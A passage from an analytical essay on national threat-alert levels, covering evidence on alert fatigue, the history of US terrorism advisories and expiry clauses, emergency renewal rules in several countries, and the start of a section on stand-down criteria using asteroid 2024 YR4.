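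That benefit depends on *r*, the share of the loss that the measures avert, which was 20% in the earlier example. With that example's costs and a 4% monthly chance of attack, the level is worth holding only while *r* stays above 12.5%. If *r* shrank by 5% of its value every month, it would fall below that point after about nine months. The level would then cost more than it saved, although the danger had not changed. Officials could lower the level, but it might be better to restore the measures' effect, perhaps by bringing in fresh guards.

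Alert fatigue is a weakening response to warnings that are repeated, prolonged or often false, and it can arise in three ways. People may stop believing an alert that has often been wrong. They may stop noticing one that never changes, which psychologists call habituation. Or they may believe and notice it but lack the staff, money or energy to keep acting on it. These problems need different remedies, since more accurate warnings would restore trust but would not help guards who are exhausted.

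Most of the research concerns false alarms, which are probably the smallest problem for a level that stays high. A tornado warning soon expires and everyone can see whether a tornado came, but a quiet year at Severe doesn't clearly prove the warning wrong. Years at Severe are more likely to make people stop noticing the level, or to wear out those who have to act on it.

### Distrust after false alarms

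About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so these warnings are a good case for studying distrust. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The result held when they defined the areas and periods differently.

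They also found that false alarms affected casualties about as much as how much notice people received. The US weather service therefore could not expect to save lives by accepting more false alarms in order to warn of more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, looked for the same effect in people's own accounts and did not find it. In the summer of 2016 they surveyed about 4,000 adults in twelve southeastern states and matched the answers to five years of warnings in each person's county. The actual false-alarm ratio averaged about 87%, but respondents put it at 39%, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratio. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted,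 perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice the false alarms.

By contrast, Lim and colleagues report that an earlier survey of 804 people by Trainor and others found less protective action in counties with more false alarms, although those respondents could not estimate their local false-alarm ratio either.

False alarms may make people slower to act without stopping them altogether, which would reconcile these results. In the 2016 surveys, 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, but 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Someone who checks the television for five minutes before taking shelter can truthfully report having acted, but in a tornado that delay can be fatal. Nautilus reports that a resident of Carnation, a Washington State town with a history of false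 sirens, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

A laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) suggests that modest improvements in accuracy may not change behaviour much. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, on advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the share of false alarms had no significant effect on how often they followed the advice. But participants in an experiment risk only points or a small payment, so the casualty figures deserve more weight.

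False alarms probably increase tornado deaths, though open disbelief plays a smaller part than the story of the boy who cried wolf suggests. The finding does not apply well to a national terrorism level, because a five-minute delay makes no difference when a warning covers six months.

### Getting used to an alert

Medical software is useful for studying repeated alerts because it records each alert and how the doctor responded. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug-safety alerts sent to 112 clinicians at a network of New York health centres between January 2010 and June 2013. A typical reminder said a patient was due for a vaccine or a test. For the median clinician, about a quarter of reminders repeated one already given for the same patient that year.

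For each additional reminder they received per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. If the effect of repeats compounds, a 20-point rise would cut acceptance by about a third. The number of patient visits a clinician handled made no difference, so being busy was apparently not the cause.

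Still, these are comparisons between clinicians, and it is sometimes reasonable to ignore a repeated reminder. A doctor who decided in March that a patient should not have a test has little reason to change that decision when the same reminder appears in June.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether alerts lose their effect through the passage of time alone. They followed six newly introduced reminders and 46 clinicians month by month, and found no pattern of decline after an initial peak. In an earlier study they cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. If *r* fell in the same proportion in the terrorism example, it would go from 20% to 14%, and the higher level would still be worth its cost at a 4% monthly chance of attack.

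Air-raid alerts in Ukraine provide much stronger evidence about prolonged danger. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from about 17 million mobile devices to study 3,256 alerts between March and September 2022. They tracked movement minute by minute from ten minutes before each alert to thirty minutes after. In the first months people moved quickly after an alert began, but from July to September the response was much weaker.

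The researchers tested several innocent explanations for the decline:

- People might have been going down to nearby shelters instead of travelling. But phones dropped in altitude after alerts only in the early months, and later hardly at all.
- They might have been sheltering indoors behind two walls, as the government advised. But the response declined almost identically among people who were at least 100 metres from home.
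- They might have learned that local alerts were unreliable. But the decline was similar in places with high and low rates of false alarms.

The researchers split the sample by how long each area had been under alert in the previous 21 days. The two halves responded alike in March and April, but later the response fell further in the half that had spent longer under alert. Distance from the fighting is unlikely to explain this. Alerts are more frequent and last longer nearer the Russian and Belarusian borders, according to a specialist quoted by USAGM, the US government's international broadcasting agency. But within a given alert region, people closer to the front line responded more strongly.

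Van Dijcke and colleagues estimated that people's response to alerts prevented 1,269 to 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35% to 45% of the number recorded. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they could have avoided a further 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties, which works out to roughly 290 to 540 people in about six months.

Those estimates assume that moving after an alert protected people as much in August as in March. The false-alarm test would also miss a rational reason to respond less. An alert can be correct for a whole region while each person in it faces a very small chance of injury. People who had lived through dozens of correct alerts unharmed may have been estimating their own risk more accurately. Fatigue is a reasonable name for the drop in response that the other explanations didn't account for, but the phone data can't show what people were thinking.

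Other evidence from Ukraine suggests that people still respond to alerts but have become selective about them. Mykhailyshyna, in *Sleepless Nights, Safer Roads?*, found that each additional hour of overnight alerts in Lviv, in western Ukraine, was associated with about 10% fewer road accidents the next day. The drop was largest for accidents linked to risky driving, which suggests that people were still taking more care after a bad night. *In Ukraine mobile alerts are rarely used* (bb.lv, June 2026) quoted a man who had switched off his air-raid app in Kyiv and followed silent Telegram messages instead, because he saw no point in an alarm for a few drones 100 kilometres away. A researcher who measured only his response to the app would record him as fatigued, although he had switched to a more precise source.

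People who have stopped reacting to one alert may still react to a different one. On several days in 2022, including some around Victory Day and Independence Day, the Ukrainian government added nationwide warnings about credible intelligence to the usual local alerts. People responded about 50% more to local alerts on those days than to similar alerts at the time, even though the general response was declining. They might have been warier on those dates anyway, but if the warnings caused the increase, a country that has been at Severe for years could still get attention by moving to Critical.

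### Tired staff and stretched budgets

In hospitals, false alarms and exhaustion make each other worse, because a nurse has to check each alarm before dismissing it. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review of monitors that patients wear on the ward, covers 48 studies of their alerts and reports mainly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Staff often ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient getting worse, and sometimes switched the alarms off on purpose.

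But one clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said the hospital's alerts caused no fatigue because they were not effective enough for anyone to rely on. Guards might likewise find a long period at Severe tolerable if they had stopped responding to it.

In the United States, raising the colour-coded alert level to orange created extra work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008), some cities cancelled police leave, increased patrols at ports, and had officers check bridges, shopping centres and places of worship. A police force can cancel leave for two weeks, but it would lose officers if it did so for five years.

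The US Conference of Mayors surveyed 145 cities and estimated the extra cost of security during heightened alerts at $70 million a week. At that rate, the 25-day alert in March and April 2003 would have cost $250 million, and a full year at orange about $3.6 billion. The mayors were asking Washington for money at the time, so they had an incentive to estimate high. But even a single measure, random car searches at Atlanta's airport, reportedly cost $180,000 a month, which the city's police and the airport had to pay themselves.

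Some of the burden fell outside security budgets. Schools cancelled trips to Washington, and tourism declined there and in New York and Chicago. Cost also limited which measures cities would take. When the Secretary of Homeland Security advised Philadelphia's mayor to close a street beside Independence Hall, the mayor understood the warning but refused because of the effect on traffic and tourism. A more accurate alert might not have changed his mind.

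An emergency measure can also become routine if it lasts long enough. DHS put flights on orange in August 2006, and according to the Congressional Research Service they were still on orange in January 2008. Over seventeen months, an agency can hire permanent staff and include the cost in its annual budget. This relieves the exhaustion, but part of the emergency effort is now routine, which leaves less capacity in reserve for the next rise.

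The UK's middle threat levels, including Severe, share a response level and probably exhaust few people, whereas at Critical, soldiers have stood guard. Exhaustion is therefore a strong argument against staying at Critical for months but a weak one against a long period at Severe.

### Whether anyone was still watching the colours

By 2009 the US national level had been yellow for three years. That September, a panel of experts and officials reviewed the system and judged that it met with "indifference" at best and, at worst, a disturbing lack of public confidence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* (2009). The panel did not separate boredom with the yellow level from distrust of DHS.

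DHS had largely stopped relying on the colours. When federal agents arrested Najibullah Zazi that month over a suspected bomb plot, they sent advisories to local police and did not change the alert level. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told The Christian Science Monitor that the level was a blunt instrument because raising it would trigger specific measures that the available information did not justify.

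Distrust had begun much earlier, while the level was still changing. In June 2003, after four orange alerts in nine months, Secretary of Homeland Security Tom Ridge told reporters that DHS was worried about the system's credibility. Critics complained that most of the alerts named no place or target and gave no advice. The alerts were both frequent and vague, so it is hard to say which caused the distrust.

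In his master's thesis, *Improbable Success*, the Arizona emergency manager Cox (2010) blamed the system for the opposite problem. He wrote that it had caused "widespread emotional overreaction" among the public and heavy costs for local governments. The two complaints may describe different times, since people can be alarmed when the level rises and bored two weeks later. In Davis and Silver's surveys, the extra worry that came with an alert had faded after a week. If that pattern is general, a long period at a raised level gets almost all of its public attention in the first few days.

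People can't grow tired of a signal that never reaches them, and many of those who were supposed to act on a change in the alert level learned about it late or not at all. The police chief of Dover, Delaware, told a Senate committee in April 2003 that his department had never received official notice of a change and relied on the news. The police chief of Portland, Maine, learned of changes from CNN and heard from state authorities eight hours later.

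### What a national level asks people to do

People are expected to take shelter within minutes of a tornado warning or an air-raid alert, and a clinical reminder calls for an immediate decision. The public is not expected to take any specific action in response to the UK's threat level. If most commuters behave the same way at Severe as at Substantial, they have no response to the higher level that could weaken over time, and studies of people ignoring sirens have little bearing on them.

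The level could still lose its effect on staff. Guards might search bags less carefully in the third year at Severe than in the first month, or managers might stop checking whether they search at all. A long period at Severe could also weaken the public's response to Critical, though the Ukrainian results are mildly encouraging on that point.

Alternatively, the level may never have had much effect. If officers do the same work at either level, as British Transport Police intended in 2009, staying at Severe takes little extra effort but adds no protection. Supporters of the insurance argument therefore need to show that the level changes what people do, as well as that keeping it high takes little effort.

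Those who favor saving a warning for later also need to show that people respond better after a rest. Ancker and colleagues mention research in which doctors overrode a smaller share of alerts after a clinic discontinued the irrelevant ones. But removing the alerts that doctors override most would lower that share even if no doctor became more attentive.

### A trial for standing levels

A government that has decided to withdraw extra measures could test, at little risk, whether they have lost their effect. It could choose, say, 200 railway stations where it was willing to lower the measures, and do so at a few each month in random order. No station would lose protection that officials still wanted, and for several months they could compare stations on heightened measures with similar ones at the ordinary level.

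Inspectors would then leave unattended bags or try to enter restricted areas, without warning the staff, and record how often someone intervened. They would also ask staff to name the current threat level and say what they do differently at that level. If someone intervenes in around 60% of tests, the trial would need about 385 tests in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop to 50%. In practice it would need more, because staff at the same station tend to perform alike.

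The trial could also distinguish habituation from exhaustion. Some of the stations still waiting to stand down would get fresh guards but keep the same briefings and notices, while others would keep their guards but get new briefings. If fresh guards restored performance, the original guards were probably tired, and the remedy would be money for more guards. If new briefings restored it, staff had probably stopped noticing the old ones. A record of false reports at each station would help show whether distrust played a part.

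When the threat next rose, inspectors would repeat the tests at every station. If staff who had spent a year at the lower level did better than staff who had just finished a long alert, lowering the level would have preserved some of the warning's effect. Otherwise, officials could decide how long to keep the level high based on danger and cost alone, without worrying that a long alert would weaken the warning.

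## Whether expiry dates bring levels down

A government can give an alert level an expiry date so that it ends even if nobody wants to sign a reduction. The United States did this in 2011, when it replaced a colour scale that had no end dates with a system in which every alert expires. The change provides only a rough before-and-after test of expiry clauses, because DHS changed other things at the same time, including how specific a threat had to be before it told the public.

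### Nine years of colours

The colour scale began on 12 March 2002, at yellow. It had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). DHS later published a chronology of every change up to 2006, usually with a reason. All but one of the raises were to orange.

| Raised | Lowered | Days | Where it applied | Reason given for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
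| 10 Sep 2002 | 24 Sep 2002 | 14 | Whole country | Anniversary of the 2001 attacks had passed, some plots disrupted |
| 7 Feb 2003 | 27 Feb 2003 | 20 | Whole country | End of the Hajj had passed, protective steps taken |
| 17 Mar 2003 | 16 Apr 2003 | 30 | Whole country | Review of intelligence |
| 20 May 2003 | 30 May 2003 | 10 | Whole country | Fewer warnings, Memorial Day had passed |
| 21 Dec 2003 | 9 Jan 2004 | 19 | Whole country | Holidays had passed, threat had diminished |
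| 1 Aug 2004 | 10 Nov 2004 | 101 | Financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington | Permanent protection in place |
| 7 Jul 2005 | 12 Aug 2005 | 36 | Mass transit | Long-term protection in place |
| 10 Aug 2006 | 13 Aug 2006 | 3 | Flights from the UK (red) | None given |
| 10 Aug 2006 | Never | 1,720 | All other flights | The scale ended on 26 April 2011 |

In *The Current Threat Level*, Carafano and Zuckerman (2010) counted 17 changes in the alert level, none of them to blue or green. Schneier attributed the absence of these lower colours to fear of blame.

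The nationwide alert level doesn't appear to have ratcheted above yellow. The five nationwide orange alerts lasted 19 days on average and covered 93 of the 3,332 days the scale was in use, or less than 3%. The whole country was never at orange again after January 2004. In four of the five cases, officials cited the passing of a date as part of their reason for lowering the level. Those alerts had something close to an unwritten expiry date from the start.

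The alert level for aviation stayed at orange for nearly five years. This fits the prediction that levels fall quickly when the people who bear the burden can complain to those in charge. Mayors paid for extra policing during a nationwide orange alert and protested the cost, while much of the burden of the aviation alert fell on passengers. But terrorists kept trying to attack aircraft, including one over Detroit in December 2009, so the danger may have justified a long alert.

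### The 15-day rule

In July 2009 Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano asked a task force to review the scale. Its chairs were Fran Townsend, who had advised President Bush on homeland security, and William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA. According to Associated Press (2009), the group was meant partly to provide "political cover" for any changes, so officials apparently expected blame even for redesigning the scale.

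The task force saw a central flaw in the system: the level rose more easily than it fell. "The escalators need to run both ways," its members wrote in an executive summary that Security Debrief reprinted. They proposed cutting the five levels to three and making "guarded" the normal state. Any higher alert would return to guarded within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up, a default they called a "forcing mechanism". They also wanted DHS to tell the public, after each alert, what had happened to the threat.

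The members had not fully settled how the default would work. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records Townsend saying that they had discussed both an automatic drop in the level and a set of triggers. Either way, the Secretary would have to explain the intelligence behind a decision to keep the level raised. Harold Schaitberger, who led the firefighters' union, asked how quickly the level would return to guarded, since New York and Washington seemed to him permanently at orange. Webster replied that most of the country was at yellow, and that under the proposal "the burden is on those that want to keep it".

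A strict 15-day limit would have changed the nationwide record very little. Two of the five alerts were already shorter than that, and cutting the other three to 15 days would have removed 24 days at orange. But to keep flights at orange until 2011, officials would have needed credible intelligence more than 110 times if each extension also lasted 15 days.

The new baseline might have mattered more than the deadline. Under the proposal, the country would have spent most of its time at guarded instead of elevated. The change was partly one of label, because the task force also believed that the United States would always have to be on guard against terrorism. But it would still have given officials a way to lower the alert from elevated, which DHS had never done.

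DHS went further and abolished the baseline threat level. Its National Terrorism Advisory System, which began on 26 April 2011, had two grades of alert, "elevated" and "imminent", both for specific and credible threats. Each alert had an end date, though the Secretary could extend it. When no alert was in force, there was no level, so an alert could end without anyone having to declare the country fairly safe.

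### From permanent yellow to repeated bulletins

For more than four and a half years, DHS issued nothing under the new system, even after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. Security Magazine's *Homeland Security to Begin Issuing New Threat Advisories* (2015) reported the system's first use on 16 December 2015, two weeks after a couple inspired by Islamic State killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The Secretary, Jeh Johnson, issued a bulletin rather than an alert. Bulletins were a new type of notice for general trends and did not require a specific threat.

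Bulletins also had end dates, but DHS usually issued a new one when the old one expired. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* (2019), a web page that the department kept adding to, lists 11 bulletins between December 2015 and March 2020. The first nine were general warnings that lasted between four and six months, and DHS replaced each of the first eight within about a day of its expiry. It summarised five in a row, from November 2017 to July 2019, in identical words. A renewal that repeats the previous wording is weak evidence that anyone has reassessed the threat.

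The choice of expiry date can also make renewal more likely. In June 2016 DHS announced that its latest bulletin would expire just before the holiday season, when it would reassess the threat. It makes sense to review the threat then, but that is a bad time for an official to let a terrorism warning lapse. DHS issued another bulletin in November and wrote that its basic assessment had not changed.

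DHS handled warnings about particular events differently. On 4 January 2020, the day after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, it issued a two-week bulletin about possible retaliation. Four hours after that bulletin expired, DHS replaced it with a two-month one, which lapsed on 18 March without a successor. The general bulletin had already expired in January. The Iran warning is the best example of expiry working as designed. However, it lapsed five days after the President declared a national emergency over Covid-19, so officials may have let it end because they were occupied with the pandemic.

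The general warnings returned in January 2021. The Virginia Fusion Center, a state office that shares intelligence with local agencies, called the May 2023 bulletin the eighth since then. DHS wrote in that bulletin that the country "remains in a heightened threat environment". A commentator in Government Technology's *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* said, "It's good for the next six months."

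In September 2023 DHS decided to replace its regular bulletins with an annual threat assessment. According to HSToday, it would reserve advisories for specific or imminent threats and for changes in the threat level. The last bulletin expired on 24 November and was not renewed. Less than a month earlier, the director of the FBI had told senators that the war between Israel and Hamas had raised the threat of attacks in the United States, so the bulletin does not seem to have ended because the danger had fallen.

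The next bulletin came 19 months later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025) noted. DHS did not issue one when a man inspired by Islamic State killed 14 people in New Orleans on 1 January 2025. It published the new bulletin on 22 June, the day after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) gave an expiry date of 22 September, and DHS let the bulletin lapse.

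By then DHS had issued 20 bulletins. In 17 cases, another bulletin was already in force when one expired, or followed within about two weeks. From the start of the new system to 1 December 2026, a public warning was in force about 47% of the time, assuming that DHS issued none after June 2025. Under the colour scale, the level was always yellow or above. The new system therefore did allow periods with no warning, but most of that time came from two long stretches in which DHS chose not to issue anything.

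### Silence during a war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader. On the same day, DHS privately warned police forces about lone attackers and hackers, according to Newsmax's *Cities Heighten Security Protocols Amid Internal DHS Alert* (2026). DHS considered a large-scale attack unlikely but thought Iran and its allies probably posed a persistent threat of targeted attacks. New York, Washington, Los Angeles and Philadelphia all increased security. DHS did not issue a public bulletin, although it had issued one within a day of the more limited American strikes in June 2025.

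In HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), the security consultant Charles Sowell asked why there was no current advisory. According to a notice on the advisory website, staff had not updated it since 17 February because DHS had lost its funding. Sowell did not think that was a good enough explanation. Another emerged on 7 March, when *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats* (Jao, Hesson and Bose, 2026) reported that the White House had stopped a federal bulletin, "at least for now". In mid-March, Salon (2026) still found no current advisory.

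By then DHS had also stopped publishing the annual assessment that was supposed to replace the bulletins. Tom Warrick, a former DHS counterterrorism official, called the silence "baffling" after a series of attacks, according to Newswav's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office*.

Warnings continued through other channels. In September 2026 ABC News, which had seen a federal bulletin about the 9/11 anniversary, quoted a DHS spokesperson describing the threat as "heightened and increasingly complex" (*Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary*, 2026). On 18 November the Director of National Intelligence told Congress that threats linked to Iran had "increased significantly" (Report, *US intelligence says terrorist threats from Iran have increased*, 2026). A few days later, federal agencies warned the aviation industry (Camp, *Federal Agencies Send Terror Warning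 Ahead of Thanksgiving Travel Week*, 2026). The notice went to airlines, cargo carriers and airports after al-Qaeda supporters praised an attempted hijacking, but officials knew of no specific, credible plot, according to a Greek report (Debater, *Συναγερμός στις ΗΠΑ πριν από την Ημέρα των Ευχαριστιών*). DHS seems to have issued no new public bulletin by the end of November.

Expiry dates therefore did little to stop the ratchet. For years DHS renewed its general warnings almost automatically, and by the time the renewals ended, officials were instead using their discretion to decide whether to issue a warning at all. A standing scale at least makes inaction visible. If the colours had still existed in March 2026, people could have asked why the level was yellow during a war with Iran. With expiring alerts, the absence of a current alert can mean that the danger is low, that officials prefer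 private warnings, or that nobody is updating the website.

The bulletins are in one respect a weak test of expiry clauses, because they mostly asked people to stay alert and report suspicious activity. Renewing one had almost no downside for DHS, and the public lost little when one lapsed. Emergency powers and health emergencies have more serious consequences.

### Renewal by signature, by vote and by committee

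Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop national emergencies from continuing indefinitely. Four were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Under the Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the President publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. The President doesn't have to produce new evidence to continue the emergency.

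President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since Carter has renewed the emergency, more than 40 times in total. The Pacific Legal Foundation counts 51 national emergencies in effect, which suggests that this case is not unusual.

Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions. If the Iran emergency lapsed, the government would lose the legal basis for some of its measures and might appear to be making a concession, whereas renewing it requires only a brief notice. President Obama declared an emergency over swine flu under the same law in October 2009, but nobody had a strong interest in keeping it, and it lapsed after a year.

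As a further check, the Act originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency without the President's consent, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the President can veto, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the override failed. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and was planning to end the emergency a month later anyway.

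In France, ministers can declare a state of emergency for 12 days. Only parliament can extend it, by passing a law that sets an end date. Ministers declared one on the night of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, and parliament extended it six times, by two to seven months each time. It ended on 1 November 2017.

The votes did make some difference. When French legislators extended the state of emergency in May 2016, they left out the power to search homes without a judge's approval. On 14 July President Hollande said the state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week, parliament had extended the emergency for six months and restored the search power.

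It is hard to say whether fear of blame or the new evidence caused that reversal. The Nice attack was certainly evidence of danger, but much less clearly evidence that emergency powers would help, since they were already in force. As the official's version of the holding rule implies, politicians have a reason to keep measures after an attack whether or not they work.

Some emergency powers survived the end of France's state of emergency. A law of October 2017 let the authorities set up security zones, close places of worship, restrict suspects' movements and search homes, though searches now required a judge's permission. Parliament set these powers to expire in December 2020, extended them to July 2021, and then made them permanent. Looking only at when the state of emergency ended would therefore miss the powers that continued in modified form.

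The World Health Organization (WHO) reviews its emergencies more often. When its Director-General declares an international health emergency, he also issues temporary recommendations to governments. These expire after three months unless he renews them, so a committee of outside experts has to meet regularly to advise him. The committee publishes its reasons.

Polio has been an international emergency since May 2014, and the committee has met more than 40 times. WHO declared an emergency over mpox in July 2022 and ended it in May 2023, after 292 days. It declared another in August 2024, when a newer strain was spreading in central Africa, and ended it in September 2025, after 387 days.

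Polio and mpox fell under the same rule, so the review timetable cannot explain why the emergency status ended for mpox but not for polio. WHO wants to eradicate polio, so even a few cases can justify continuing the emergency. Recorded cases of wild polio fell from 359 in 2014 to 6 in 2021, but rose again to 99 in 2024. For mpox, the committee needed only to decide that the outbreak was no longer an extraordinary event requiring a coordinated international response. Polio is the only one of the eight emergencies WHO declared from 2009 to 2024 that has not ended. Regular reviews will not bring a level down if the condition for lowering it is close to zero danger.

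| System | Who renews | How long a renewal lasts | Are new reasons needed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism bulletins | The department that issued them | Usually 4 to 6 months | No | Repeated renewal, then long silences |
| US national emergencies | The President | 1 year | No | Sanctions emergencies last for decades |
| French state of emergency | Parliament | 2 to 7 months in 2015–2017 | The government must win a vote | Six extensions, then partial transfer to ordinary law |
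| WHO health emergencies | The Director-General, on experts' advice | 3 months | Yes, in practice | Most end; polio continues |

### How hard a renewal has to be

The official's version of the holding rule helps to explain these results. The earlier example put the blame for an attack after a signed reduction at 10 and the official's own cost of another month at the higher level, *h*, at 0.01. Suppose that an attack after an unsigned lapse brings less blame, *B*′ = 2. Let *k* be the trouble of renewing once and *n* the number of months each renewal lasts. By letting the level lapse, the official risks a loss of *n* × *p* × *B*′ over that period. Renewing costs *n* × *h* + *k*. The official will therefore renew whenever

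*p* > (*h* + *k* / *n*) / *B*′.

If renewal takes only a signature and *k* is practically zero, the threshold is 0.5% a month. That is five times the threshold when someone had to sign the reduction, but still far below the 2.5% that would suit the country. If each renewal instead requires extensive paperwork and an awkward hearing, so that *k* is 0.04, monthly renewals raise the threshold to 2.5%, the same as the country's. Annual renewals raise it to only about 0.7%, because the paperwork and hearing come once a year. If people blame a lapse as harshly as a signed reduction, all three renewal thresholds fall to a fifth of these values.

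Renewal can also be required too often. With the same hearing every 15 days, the official would let the level lapse whenever the monthly chance of attack fell below 4.5%. At 4%, the level would lapse even though it was still worth keeping. Busywork makes every renewal harder, including justified ones.

A requirement for fresh evidence should better distinguish current threats from past ones, because it is easy to meet when the threat is obvious and hard to meet when it has gone. But when the danger is uncertain, the 15-day rule could lower the level too soon. At the attack rates used earlier, 15 days without an attack reduce the odds that the danger is high by only about 6%, so an agency with no new intelligence could still have good reason to think the danger remained. In the example where an attack justified just over five months at the higher level, a strict 15-day rule would end the alert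 about five months too soon.

The reviewer should therefore ask for an up-to-date argument, which may rest partly on old evidence. If the agency expected to need five months of quiet, it can say so at the first renewal and show how much of that time has passed. By the tenth renewal, the agency should have to do more than repeat the original warning.

Legal scholars are also divided on sunset clauses. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen argued that they suit new and poorly understood risks, because legislators can decide again once they know more. A government that needs a renewal also has a reason to share what it knows. Rebecca Kysar, who studied expiring American tax breaks in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), was more sceptical because she thought each deadline gave lobbyists and politicians another chance to trade favours. An alert level has fewer obvious beneficiaries than a tax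 break, but security contractors could lobby for its renewal in the same way.

The effect of an expiry date depends a good deal on whether the people who renew the measure are independent of those who want it. After bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in November 1974, the British Parliament passed a temporary anti-terrorism law within days. Parliament had to renew the law regularly, but governments usually had a majority and the debates became routine. Parliament renewed or re-enacted the powers for 26 years, then passed a permanent law in 2000.

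In Canada, two of the powers created after September 2001 were due to expire in early 2007. One allowed preventive arrest, and the other let judges compel witnesses to answer questions in terrorism investigations. The government wanted to extend both, but they lapsed because it lacked a majority and could not get enough votes from other parties. The House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extension. The powers had hardly been used, which made them easier to give up. Parliament brought them back in 2013, when the same party governed with a majority.

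American states have also set expiry dates for their own agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and more than 30 other states followed. Several later dropped their laws because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system, in which permanent staff examine each agency before the legislature votes, and has abolished dozens of agencies since 1977. Legislators rarely have the time or information to challenge an agency's account of itself. The Texas staff solve that problem, which also affects alerts, although closing a redundant licensing board is safer than lowering a terrorism level.

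In *The Emergency Constitution*, Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring more votes to renew a state of emergency the longer it lasts. A simple majority of legislators could keep it going for the first two or three months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and any further extension 80%. This would counter habitual renewal better than a fixed threshold does, because a minority of just over 20% could eventually end the emergency.

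The small minority may be wrong to end the emergency. Ackerman's scale makes an emergency easier to end as it gets older, yet a danger can be as great in the tenth month as in the first. His proposal suits detention without trial, where every extra month seriously harms the people held, but it suits bag searches less well.

### Protection that lapses by neglect

An expiry clause can also remove a measure that almost everyone wants to keep. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, DHS inspected the security of about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites and checked their workers' names against a terrorist watch list. The programme's legal authority was due to expire on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it. One senator objected to passing it without a debate, the summer recess began, and the programme lapsed. Two years later, Congress had still not restored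 it.

The programme lapsed even though nobody had decided that terrorists had lost interest in chemical plants. A supporter of expiry clauses could reply that companies kept many of their fences and cameras, but that was luck. The supporter could also say that a programme Congress cared about more would have survived, but this assumes that legislators' attention is a good guide to danger.

The holding rule can be used to roughly compare an accidental lapse with a needless renewal. In the earlier example, an accidental lapse at a 4% monthly chance of attack costs the country £6 million a month, because it loses £16 million of protection to save £10 million. A needless renewal at a 1% chance also costs £6 million a month. If the two errors were equally common, the country would gain nothing from an expiry clause.

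The expected loss from an accidental lapse rises with the danger, reaching £30 million at a 10% monthly chance of attack, while a needless month never wastes more than the £10 million holding cost. Expiry clauses therefore suit measures that are expensive to hold and guard against a modest danger better than cheap measures against a very large one.

Neglect is also easier to correct when someone notices it. Banks would notice if sanctions on Iran ended overnight, but few people outside DHS had reason to check when the last terrorism bulletin of 2020 expired in March.

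## How stand-down criteria are written

An expiry date ends an alert whether or not the danger has passed. A stand-down criterion ties lowering the alert level to evidence, but someone has to write it before anyone knows how the danger will end. Writing one is fairly easy for an asteroid, because its path follows known laws, and very hard for a volcano. Ebola outbreaks and nuclear accidents fall in between.

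### Asteroids

Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 50 metres across, in December 2024, and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. They rate such dangers on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision "capable of localized destruction", according to the definition quoted in *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*. Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, says in Smithsonian magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat* that an object less than about 100 metres across drops to level 0 once its chance of impact falls below 1 in 1,000.

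| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Passes 1% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.27% | 1 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

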